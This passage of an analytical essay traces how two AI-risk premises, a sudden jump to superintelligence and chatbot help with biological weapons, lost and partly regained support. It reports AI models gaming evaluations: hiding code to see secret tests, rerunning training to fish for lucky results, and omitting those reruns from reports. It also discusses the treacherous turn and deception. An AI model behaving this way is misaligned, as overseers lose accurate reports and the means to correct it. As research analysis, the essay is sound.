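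MIRI's researchers bear some responsibility for the confusion. Soares said he usually started with the fragility of human values, because it was the easiest step for a new audience, and explained motivation later. Many people evidently remembered the first step and missed the rest. Bensinger said that, in retrospect, MIRI's earlier work should have been more explicit about the importance of motivation.

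Barnett's prediction about the cauldron has mostly held up, in that models rarely ruin a simple task by taking instructions too literally. When they do go wrong, misunderstanding is often not the reason. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the model hid code in its submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests. A modern version of Mickey's broom would recognise that he didn't want a flood, but it would be unclear whether it had been trained to avoid one or only to get a good score.

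## The expectation of a sudden jump to superintelligence

MIRI's researchers worried about badly chosen goals partly because they thought an AI might become too powerful to correct before anyone noticed the fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a single system could, within days or weeks, improve itself from modest ability to *superintelligence*, meaning ability far beyond the best humans in almost every field. Several concerns about AI shared this premise. In the late 2010s many people working on AI safety stopped relying on it but kept warning of catastrophe for other reasons. The premise has since regained some support because AI systems now do some of the work of AI research.

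### How one system might pull ahead

People in the field call the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence a *takeoff*. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, outlined the argument for a sudden takeoff in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In this argument, somebody builds an AI about as capable as a person. Because the AI is software, its owners can make it think faster than anyone alive by running it on much more computing power. It can also do AI research, so it improves its own program. The improved version is a better researcher and improves the program again.

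In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the speed of this process as a fraction. If *I* is the system's intelligence, then

d*I*/d*t* = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve further. Once the system does its own research, the effort grows with its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If each improvement makes the next one proportionately easier, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. But if research gets harder as fast as the system gets better, progress is steady, even with the system doing all the work. Bostrom thought a takeoff would probably be explosive.

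People who expected a sudden jump to superintelligence most liked to cite human evolution as evidence. Humans have gone to the moon, yet relatively few generations separate them from ancestors who could do little more than chimpanzees, which make only crude tools. Yudkowsky also thought that one insight into how intelligence works might let a project leap ahead.

Garfinkel pointed out that the argument usually assumed an earlier jump. In what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky, AI changes the world very little until somebody suddenly has a machine with the full range of human abilities. The machine starts to improve itself only after that. Writers had discussed self-improvement at length, but Garfinkel found hardly any published argument that the human-level machine would arrive so abruptly, and he recalled none in *Superintelligence*.

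### The concerns that used the premise

| Concern | If the jump is sudden | If progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can learn from mistakes | The first serious failure may be the last | Weaker systems fail earlier and do less harm |
| One system or group takes control | A lead of a few weeks could be decisive | Rivals have systems that are nearly as good |
| An AI hides its aims until it can win | It may never pass through a stage of lying badly | People can catch clumsier systems lying |
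| Researchers must solve alignment beforehand | The deadline may come without warning | They can test solutions as systems improve, with help from other AIs |

The concern that one system will take control depends on the premise of a sudden jump, because such a system would need an enormous lead over every other AI. The other concerns depend on it only partly. For example, an AI with aims that people would reject has a reason to hide them however fast the technology is moving, since people who knew about those aims might switch it off. Bostrom called the moment when it stops pretending the *treacherous turn*. But whether people will have seen less competent deception before then depends on how fast the technology moves.

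Garfinkel thought that with millions of AI systems in use, somebody should notice a general tendency to deceive well before any system could destroy the world. He noted that children lie long before they are good at it, and that a robotic gripper in a simulation had already learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object.

He also doubted that alignment was a separate task with a deadline. A house-cleaning robot trained with rewards for removing dust may rip open the cushions. Nobody would sell that robot, so its makers have to improve its goals before they have a useful product. This is a good reason to expect companies to fix faults that customers can see, but a weaker reason to expect them to fix an AI that behaves well only because it expects a reward.

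### The objections of Hanson and Christiano

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky used a blog they shared to debate the idea of a sudden takeoff, which Yudkowsky called "foom". Hanson returned to the subject in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a reply to Bostrom. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements, which organisations copy from one another or buy and sell. To take over the world, one project would have to improve itself faster than everybody else combined. Hanson thought that machine intelligence might one day make the world economy double in months or even weeks, but with the gains spread across many firms and machines.

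Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the case for gradual progress in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). He mainly argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at AI research, somebody will build one that is fairly good at it, because even that would be very profitable. In response to the comparison with chimpanzees, he argued that evolution had not selected for the ability to build rockets, so large gains in that ability may have gone unexploited for a long time. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities, so they should miss fewer such gains.

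In the forum post *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has seen. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, so even the best-known advocate of gradual progress had not rejected the premise of a sudden jump.

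The following years mostly went as Hanson and Christiano had expected. Language models improved as companies trained them with more computing power, and their errors in predicting text fell along fairly smooth curves. Several companies built systems of similar ability within months of one another. METR, which tests AI models, measured the length of tasks by how long they took people. The length of the tasks that models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This record is strong evidence against the brain in a box, since AI was useful and widely sold long before it could do everything a person can. It is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does the research, because people did nearly all of the research for most of that period.

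Progress can also be gradual and still very fast. A doubling every four months is an eightfold increase in a year. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay about a study by Tom Davidson, compares this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. The study, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, models takeoff as a result of growing computing power and better algorithms. Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He gave about a 10% chance to less than three months, 25% to less than a year and 50% to less than three years. So even without relying on one sudden breakthrough, his model leaves a substantial chance that takeoff would finish before most governments could pass a law in response.

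### A field changes its reasons

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) describes how the case for worrying about AI had changed. Adamczewski wrote it at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and credited many of the ideas to Garfinkel, so his study and Garfinkel's do not independently confirm each other.

In Adamczewski's account, *Superintelligence* presented misaligned AI as the source of danger, assumed a sudden jump, and concluded that an existential catastrophe (one that would destroy humanity's future) was likely. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace later dropped the assumption of a jump. They argued that if companies spread misaligned AIs throughout the economy, human values would gradually lose their influence over what happens. People could lose control this way if AIs in general were far ahead of them, even if no single AI were far enough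 ahead of the others to take over.

Other writers proposed dangers that did not depend on a jump or on misalignment. People might misuse AI, AI might raise the risk of war between great powers, or competition might erode what people value. Adamczewski noted that these dangers would rarely threaten humanity's whole future, and that nobody had argued for any of them in as much detail as Bostrom had for his. Adamczewski asked researchers to say which argument actually motivated them.

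Readers of *A shift in arguments for AI risk* raised good objections. One doubted that people would fix misalignment just because they saw it early, since it might be hard to correct and the system might still be "aligned enough" to be useful. Another imagined years or even decades of worsening accidents, with people around the world disagreeing bitterly about what to do and some countries banning the research while others sped it up. A third pointed out that the old and new concerns don't divide neatly by whether they involve sudden growth. The newer worry about arms races depends on people expecting a sudden gain for whoever is first, while the older question of whether an AI's values would survive when it rewrites itself doesn't depend on sudden growth.

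Garfinkel put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic arguments at under 10%, a figure he called "somewhat made up". He thought there was at least a one in three chance that technological change would eventually become radically faster, but less than a 5% chance that, if it did, the shift would take two years or less. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident with AI had fallen by roughly a factor of ten. He had become more worried about other dangers, such as political instability, but not enough to offset that drop.

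Garfinkel compared the classic argument to a published proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. A mathematician who finds these faults should stop treating the theorem as proved, but should not declare it false, because somebody may be able to repair the proof. Garfinkel likewise did not conclude that the danger was imaginary, and he still wanted AI safety research to expand.

### Whether the new reasons were good enough

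A sceptic will find this history suspicious, because people who change their reasons but keep their conclusion may have been attached to the conclusion all along. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Richard Ngo (2019), another safety researcher, counted at least six arguments, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the others. He considered three explanations for the shift. One was that readers had misunderstood the original authors, or that those authors had overemphasised some of their beliefs. He thought the other two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. He would have been surprised if any one explanation accounted for most of the change.

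The newer arguments were enough to show that AI deserved serious research, since even a modest chance of disaster justifies studying it. But in 2019 they were not enough to show that catastrophe was likely. Garfinkel complained that they amounted to a few blog posts from the past year, and said that nobody would accept such a thin case for climate change. Anyone who had given up the jump, cited those posts and remained just as confident of catastrophe had no good reason for much of that confidence.

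It is hard to say how many people did this. Garfinkel had lowered his estimate, while MIRI's researchers mostly still expected abrupt progress and so had not changed their reasons. One of Adamczewski's readers thought that many people who worried about a jump had always considered it improbable but too dangerous to ignore. Evidence of gradual progress gave such people reason to worry less, but they would have reason to stop worrying only if it made a jump extremely unlikely.

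The best reply to the sceptic came later. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report that he finished in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out an argument in six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps were true:

| Step (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AIs that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
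| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. He thought a sudden takeoff would make things worse, but none of the steps requires one, so his argument does not depend on the old premise. Its conclusion is also weaker than Bostrom's, so the conclusion has changed more than the sceptic supposes.

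Carlsmith's figure still depends partly on speed. The fifth step is the probability that people fail to correct their mistakes, and they are less likely to fail if they have decades. If gradual progress cut that probability from 40% to 20%, the total would fall to about 2.6%. The probabilities are one careful person's judgements, but a critic who rejects any of them can say which step is wrong, which was much harder to do with a story about a brain in a box.

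### AI systems that do AI research

Companies now use AI agents to develop better AI, which brings Bostrom's feedback loop closer to reality. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how far this has gone within the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

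Making a discovery is much harder than completing a task of a few hours. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, on whole projects. They had to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent method by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

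Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after correcting for the fact that its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that one would look good by luck. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol left the repeats out of its report. Newer models that had probably read the human researchers' paper did better, but still did not match the human result. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, and that progress has been exceptionally fast.

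Models show a similar weakness in research that needs judgement. In one task in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI can greatly speed up research without being able to do all of it. Earlier in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic from the inside. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible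 range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. To see how compounding can make gradual progress sudden, suppose that one stage of progress takes 12 months and doubles the speed of research. The next stage, if it requires the same amount of research, takes six months, the one after that takes three, and infinitely many stages fit into 24 months. This is Bostrom's *kI*² case. But if each stage requires twice as much research as the one before, every stage takes 12 months and progress stays steady. METR's evidence covers roughly one doubling of speed, which is too little to show which pattern will hold.

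Forecasters accordingly disagree, and the researcher Ege Erdil is among those who doubt that automated research will bring a rapid intelligence explosion.

### Which concerns come back

The premise that has returned differs from the one in *Superintelligence*. It now starts from a set of very capable systems rather than a single modest system. Companies with large staffs and huge numbers of chips run the feedback loop, and the plausible timescales are months or years. Nobody has evidence that one program could overtake the whole world in a week, so Yudkowsky's early forecast has not been confirmed. Christiano's test is also undecided, because the world economy has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one. His prediction could still fail if research inside a few companies produces superintelligence before the rest of the economy speeds up.

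The concern about one group taking control has regained some of its support, because a company whose research speeds itself up could pull away from its rivals, especially if it keeps its best models to itself. The concern about having enough time to learn from mistakes has also become stronger. If a safety problem takes a year to solve and progress has doubled in speed, the systems that need the solution will have advanced by two years' worth of progress at the old rate by the time it is ready. Both concerns are worth reconsidering for anyone who dropped them because progress was gradual.

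Garfinkel's prediction about deception has held up so far. Epoch's researchers caught the models inflating their results while the harm was small, as he said people would. But he also hoped that people would not press ahead after such warnings. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company published an account the same weekend of how AI was accelerating its own research.

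Garfinkel was also optimistic because people can see gradual change coming and prepare for it, but they need the figures to do so. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

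## Chatbots, biological weapons and openly released models

Support for the idea of a sudden jump fell and rose again over about a decade, and support for a claim about biological weapons did the same in two or three years. In 2023, researchers and AI companies warned that language models could soon give real help to a *novice*, someone with little or no laboratory training, who wanted to make a biological weapon. Several proposals, including limits on publishing the most capable models, relied on this shared premise. Controlled studies in early 2024 found no clear sign that chatbots helped. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that newer ones do, though more with written tasks than with laboratory work.

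### The warning and the proposals

The most cited evidence came from a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about causing a pandemic. The chatbots named possible pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. The paper concludes that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once somebody credibly identifies such agents.

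Others were more careful. Sandbrink (2023) argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that language models might lower the barriers to misuse, but left open how much better the models were than a search engine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Congress that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that systems would fill in all of them within two or three years unless developers added safeguards.

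The most disputed proposal was to limit the release of model *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and alter it, including its safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. Supporters of licensing wanted companies to get government permission before building or releasing the most capable models. Others wanted to make developers pay for catastrophes that their models helped cause. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to test their most advanced systems for this danger and report the results. Biosecurity specialists also wanted companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders and customers.

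### The missing comparison

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a writer who uses the name 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on whether developers should openly release highly capable models. 1a3orn thought that a case for restricting such models had to show at least that they offer information people can't easily get elsewhere (the "principle of substitution") and that a lack of this information is a large part of what stops people from making biological weapons (the "blocker principle"). For atomic bombs, by contrast, the physics is in textbooks, so governments control uranium instead.

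Many of the citations led back to the MIT exercise, which had no comparison group of students using only a search engine. 1a3orn found that a few Google searches turned up most of the alarming material. If Google had launched in 2020, someone could have run the same exercise with it and concluded that search engines were too dangerous to allow. Anthropic's statements were better evidence, but the company had not published the data behind them.

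This was an undercutting defeater, because it removed the main published reason for thinking that chatbots added to the danger without showing that they didn't. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where two of the exercise's authors worked, agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk, but added that specialists often hold evidence they think too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws based on secret evidence must be exceptionally open about their reasoning, their funding and what would change their minds. That is a fair demand, but even if it were met, outsiders still couldn't check the evidence itself.

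Other readers objected that the policy paper was about future models, and that a footnote said it did not claim existing ones were too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to this, but noted that the paper had cited experiments on current models to support its advice about future ones. One reader also warned defenders of open release that they "should not rely on the poor capabilities of current models" as their main premise. Rosert and Sauer had given similar advice to campaigners against autonomous weapons.

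### The studies of early 2024

Two studies soon made the missing comparison. In the first, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the American research organisation RAND asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a plan for one of four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

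The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 64% of such studies. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues gave chatbots to three extra teams. Two that knew little about biology or chatbots scored near the bottom, while one that was expert in chatbots scored highest of all, mainly because its members had read the scientific literature carefully.

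The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered written questions on five stages of making a biological threat, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students.

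Neither gain was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which researchers use because anyone who makes enough comparisons will eventually find a difference by luck. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy. It also pointed out that the usual statistical rules guard against false alarms, whereas people testing for danger should worry more about missing a real effect.

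### Why "no significant difference" did not mean "no effect"

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. It is low when a study has few participants who differ a lot from one another. RAND's figures allow a rough calculation of what its study could rule out. The difference between the groups was −0.22 points. Mouton and his co-authors divided this by its *standard error*, a measure of how much chance would move the difference from one study to the next, and got −0.49. The standard error was therefore 0.22 / 0.49, or about 0.45 points. With so few teams, a 95% *confidence interval*, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, extends about 2.2 standard errors on each side:

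−0.22 ± (2.2 × 0.45) ≈ −1.2 to +0.8

So the chatbots might have made plans more than a point worse, or might have improved the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3. Even if they improved plans by a full point, a study like this would find a significant difference only about half the time.

The study ruled out very large effects. The lowest score that counted as "satisfactory" was 7, and the average plan would have had to improve by 3.5 points to reach it. In 2024 it was therefore reasonable to conclude that the chatbots of summer 2023 did not turn bad plans into good ones. But the study did not justify concluding that they gave no help, and even less that their successors would give none. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful, and advised people to keep watching.

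The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view in its July 2024 report on open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them at that time and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

### Stronger models and stronger safeguards

In 2025 models began to outperform specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that arise in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 did better on it than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions chosen to match their specialities. By December, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the best models up to 60% above its baseline for experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry.

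These results made the premise more plausible, but they compared models with experts. The 2023 claim was about how much a model adds to what a novice can do with a search engine.

Developers acted before the question was settled. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models, partly because novices in its own trial had planned noticeably better with the model's help. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach its high-risk class for biology. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the company soon placed ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, in that class. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that the company did not think it acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs".

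These were sensible precautions, taken under policies that apply when a model reaches a stated level of capability. But they are weaker evidence for the premise than they may seem, because a company can add safeguards when it can't rule out a danger. Anyone who cites the decisions as proof that chatbots help novices make weapons is relying on a company's conclusion without seeing its data, a mistake 1a3orn criticised in 2023.

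### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Better comparisons were published in 2026. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with several models and some with only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for some participants, Claude Opus 4. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had tried without AI. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

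The UK institute found a similar effect. AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for a difficult virology procedure, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

When novices had to carry out such work by hand, however, those with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that stood in for those needed to produce a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models of mid-2025 with some of their safeguards switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

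Success was too rare for this comparison to show much. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Active Site, which ran the trial, had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish.

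An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared novices with and without AI on a routine laboratory task, but it was too small to establish whether AI helped them.

The computer study and the laboratory trial tested models of the same generation, so better models cannot explain why AI helped so much more in the computer study. One explanation is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people gain by doing a job and find hard to put into words. Participants in both halves of the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, the blocker principle still counts against the premise.

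Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting past a planning step that needed no laboratory skill, but only 29 of them then used an approach that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the practical work was as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes.

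This makes the trial much less reassuring about current models, but it doesn't show that novices using them would succeed, because people who avoid one mistake may make another at the next step. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise warn specialists against relying on would-be attackers' inexperience. Most of these authors work for SecureBio, which has long warned about this danger, but others could check the records behind the count of 29.

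Laboratory evidence will probably continue to lag behind the models. METR (2026) reports that the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, by which time companies had released better models. Written tests are quicker, but Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test questions no longer distinguish between models. They also found that recent gains were mostly on hard questions thought to matter for real risks.

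Amodei's forecast for 2025 or 2026 has come partly true. Models now give novices far more help with written work than a search engine does, but nobody has published good evidence that they can supply everything a novice needs in a laboratory.

The people most able to use such help may be trained scientists rather than novices. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The word "could" leaves open whether any of them meant harm. But trained scientists already have the practical skills that the novices in the trial lacked, so the trial offers little reassurance about them.

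### The case for open release

A fair argument for restricting open models has to count the large benefits people would lose. Researchers outside the big companies need a model's weights to study how it works or to retrain it. Redwood Research could experiment on models that cheat at coding tests because two companies had published their models' weights. Open release also helps universities and small firms that cannot afford to train a large model, a problem the stochastic parrots paper raised. 1a3orn argued that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh a hundred attacks like the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. 1a3orn also worried that restrictions would concentrate power over AI in a few hands.

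This side also has some historical support. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon. The median death toll in those 36 was zero.

An average over past attacks is a poor guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that releasing models able to help amateurs significantly would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping them closed and well protected. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people according to the essay. If the yearly chance rose by 0.1 percentage points, an average of 30,000 more people would die each year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about a third of a percentage point, or deadlier pandemics. The essay describes its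 estimate as quite uncertain because it depends on how many competent people want to cause a pandemic, which nobody knows. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many lives open models would save.

A defender of open release can accept that models help people trying to make biological weapons and still argue that they help doctors and vaccine developers more. This argument is better than the claim that chatbots only repeat what is on Google, which was reasonable in 2023 but is now out of date.

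### What happened to each proposal

| Proposal | Did it need the premise? | After the studies of 2024 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on releasing weights | Yes, where the argument was about biology | Little support for restricting existing models | Partly restored for the most capable models |
| Licensing | Partly, since supporters also feared other dangers | Weaker | Partly restored |
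| Developer liability | Hardly | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Testing before release | No, only a real chance that it was or would become true | Unchanged, or slightly stronger | Stronger |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | Stronger | Still strong |

Testing made sense because nobody knew whether the premise was true. The 2024 results gave no good reason to abandon the testing proposal, because only further tests could show when the answer had changed.

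Screening DNA orders guards against anyone who might misuse the product, whether they learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a degree course. OpenAI concluded from its study that dangerous information was already easy to find online, and that access to laboratories and expertise was more likely to limit an attacker. If so, controls on physical materials matter more, as 1a3orn's comparison with uranium also suggests. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still found gaps in American screening in September 2026, and doubts about chatbots cannot justify a delay in closing them.

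The case for liability depends very little on the premise, because liability adjusts to the size of the risk. Some of the researchers behind the MIT exercise later proposed that developers who release weights should have to pay for any catastrophe their models help to cause, even if they were not careless, and to carry insurance against it. If the danger is small, that insurance should be cheap. Critics in the comments on *Propaganda or Science* asked whether book authors should be liable too, and predicted that insured developers would attract lawsuits even when they were not at fault. Studies of chatbots could not settle these objections, which are about fairness and the courts.

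The case for licensing and for limits on releasing model weights weakened with the premise and has partly recovered with it. In 2023 supporters of these policies could reasonably ask for preparation but had no good evidence for restricting the models of the time. They now have good evidence that the best models help novices with written work, and some reason to expect more help in the laboratory. To justify restricting a particular model, they would still need to show that it adds substantially to what people can do with the models and tools already available.

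Much then depends on which mistakes people can undo. A government can lift a ban that proves unnecessary, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. This is a reason to test a model thoroughly before releasing it. 1a3orn doubts that governments would lift such a ban, because regulators avoid risk and rules usually get stricter over time. Supporters of restrictions could address that worry by writing the law so that the limits expire unless new tests justify renewing them.

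## What the seven cases share and where they differ

Only one of the seven premises, that an ordinary chatbot query uses a startling amount of energy or water, turned out to be plainly wrong about what people cared about most. The others weakened in part or for a while, and the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers has weakened least. The last row of the table lists proposals instead of concerns, because the dispute over biological weapons was mostly about what governments should do.

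| Case | Shared premise | How it weakened | Dependent and partly dependent concerns | Independent concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | They do not understand text | Better technology, and new evidence about how models work | Diverted research: no longer justified in its 2021 form. Misled readers: weaker on accuracy, unchanged on accountability | Cost, bias, undocumented data, leaked personal details: still justified |
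| Face recognition | It makes far more mistakes about women and people with dark skin | Better technology, though gaps between groups remain | Wrongful arrest, racial injustice: still justified, since policing contributes to both | Surveillance: stronger with accuracy; some governments accepted it and others overruled it |
| Energy and water | Each model or query uses a startling amount | Wrong or misquoted figures | Guilt about ordinary chatbot use: no longer justified, but some people still press it | Total emissions, local water and grids, disclosure: still justified, on other figures |
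| Autonomous weapons | Machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers | Mostly just an expectation that technology will improve | Danger to civilians, accountability: still justified for today's weapons | Dignity, escalation, proliferation: unaffected; dignity has become more prominent |
| Specifying values | Human values are too complicated to write down for a machine | Better technology | Literal obedience: no longer justified for everyday requests. Goals that leave something out: still a problem in training | An AI that knows what people value and pursues something else: still justified, with new evidence |
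| Sudden jump | One AI could reach superintelligence within weeks | New arguments and years of gradual progress; partly restored since | One group taking control, too little time to learn from mistakes: weaker by 2019, stronger again by 2026 | Misuse, war, gradual loss of control: mostly added after the premise weakened |
| Biological weapons | Chatbots give novices real help | A missing comparison, then studies with no clear effect; partly restored since | Limits on releasing weights, licensing: weaker in 2024, partly recovered | Testing, DNA screening: justified throughout |

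As a system improved, people who feared it would fail had less to fear, while people who feared what others would do with a working system had more. Surveillance and the spread of autonomous weapons are examples of the second kind of concern. Kristian Lum, who works on fairness in AI at the University of Chicago, made this point to her own field when ChatGPT was new. In posts quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore*, she wrote that language models were more concerning "if we view them not as bullshit but as a powerful tool".

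### Four patterns

The best-documented pattern is that a concern survives when it has support that doesn't depend on the weakened premise. In six of the seven cases, critics had published an independent reason before the premise weakened, so anyone can check that they didn't invent it afterwards. In the seventh, the sudden jump, most of the independent reasons came later. But a concern can survive as an argument and still lose in practice, as those about undocumented data and autonomous weapons did.

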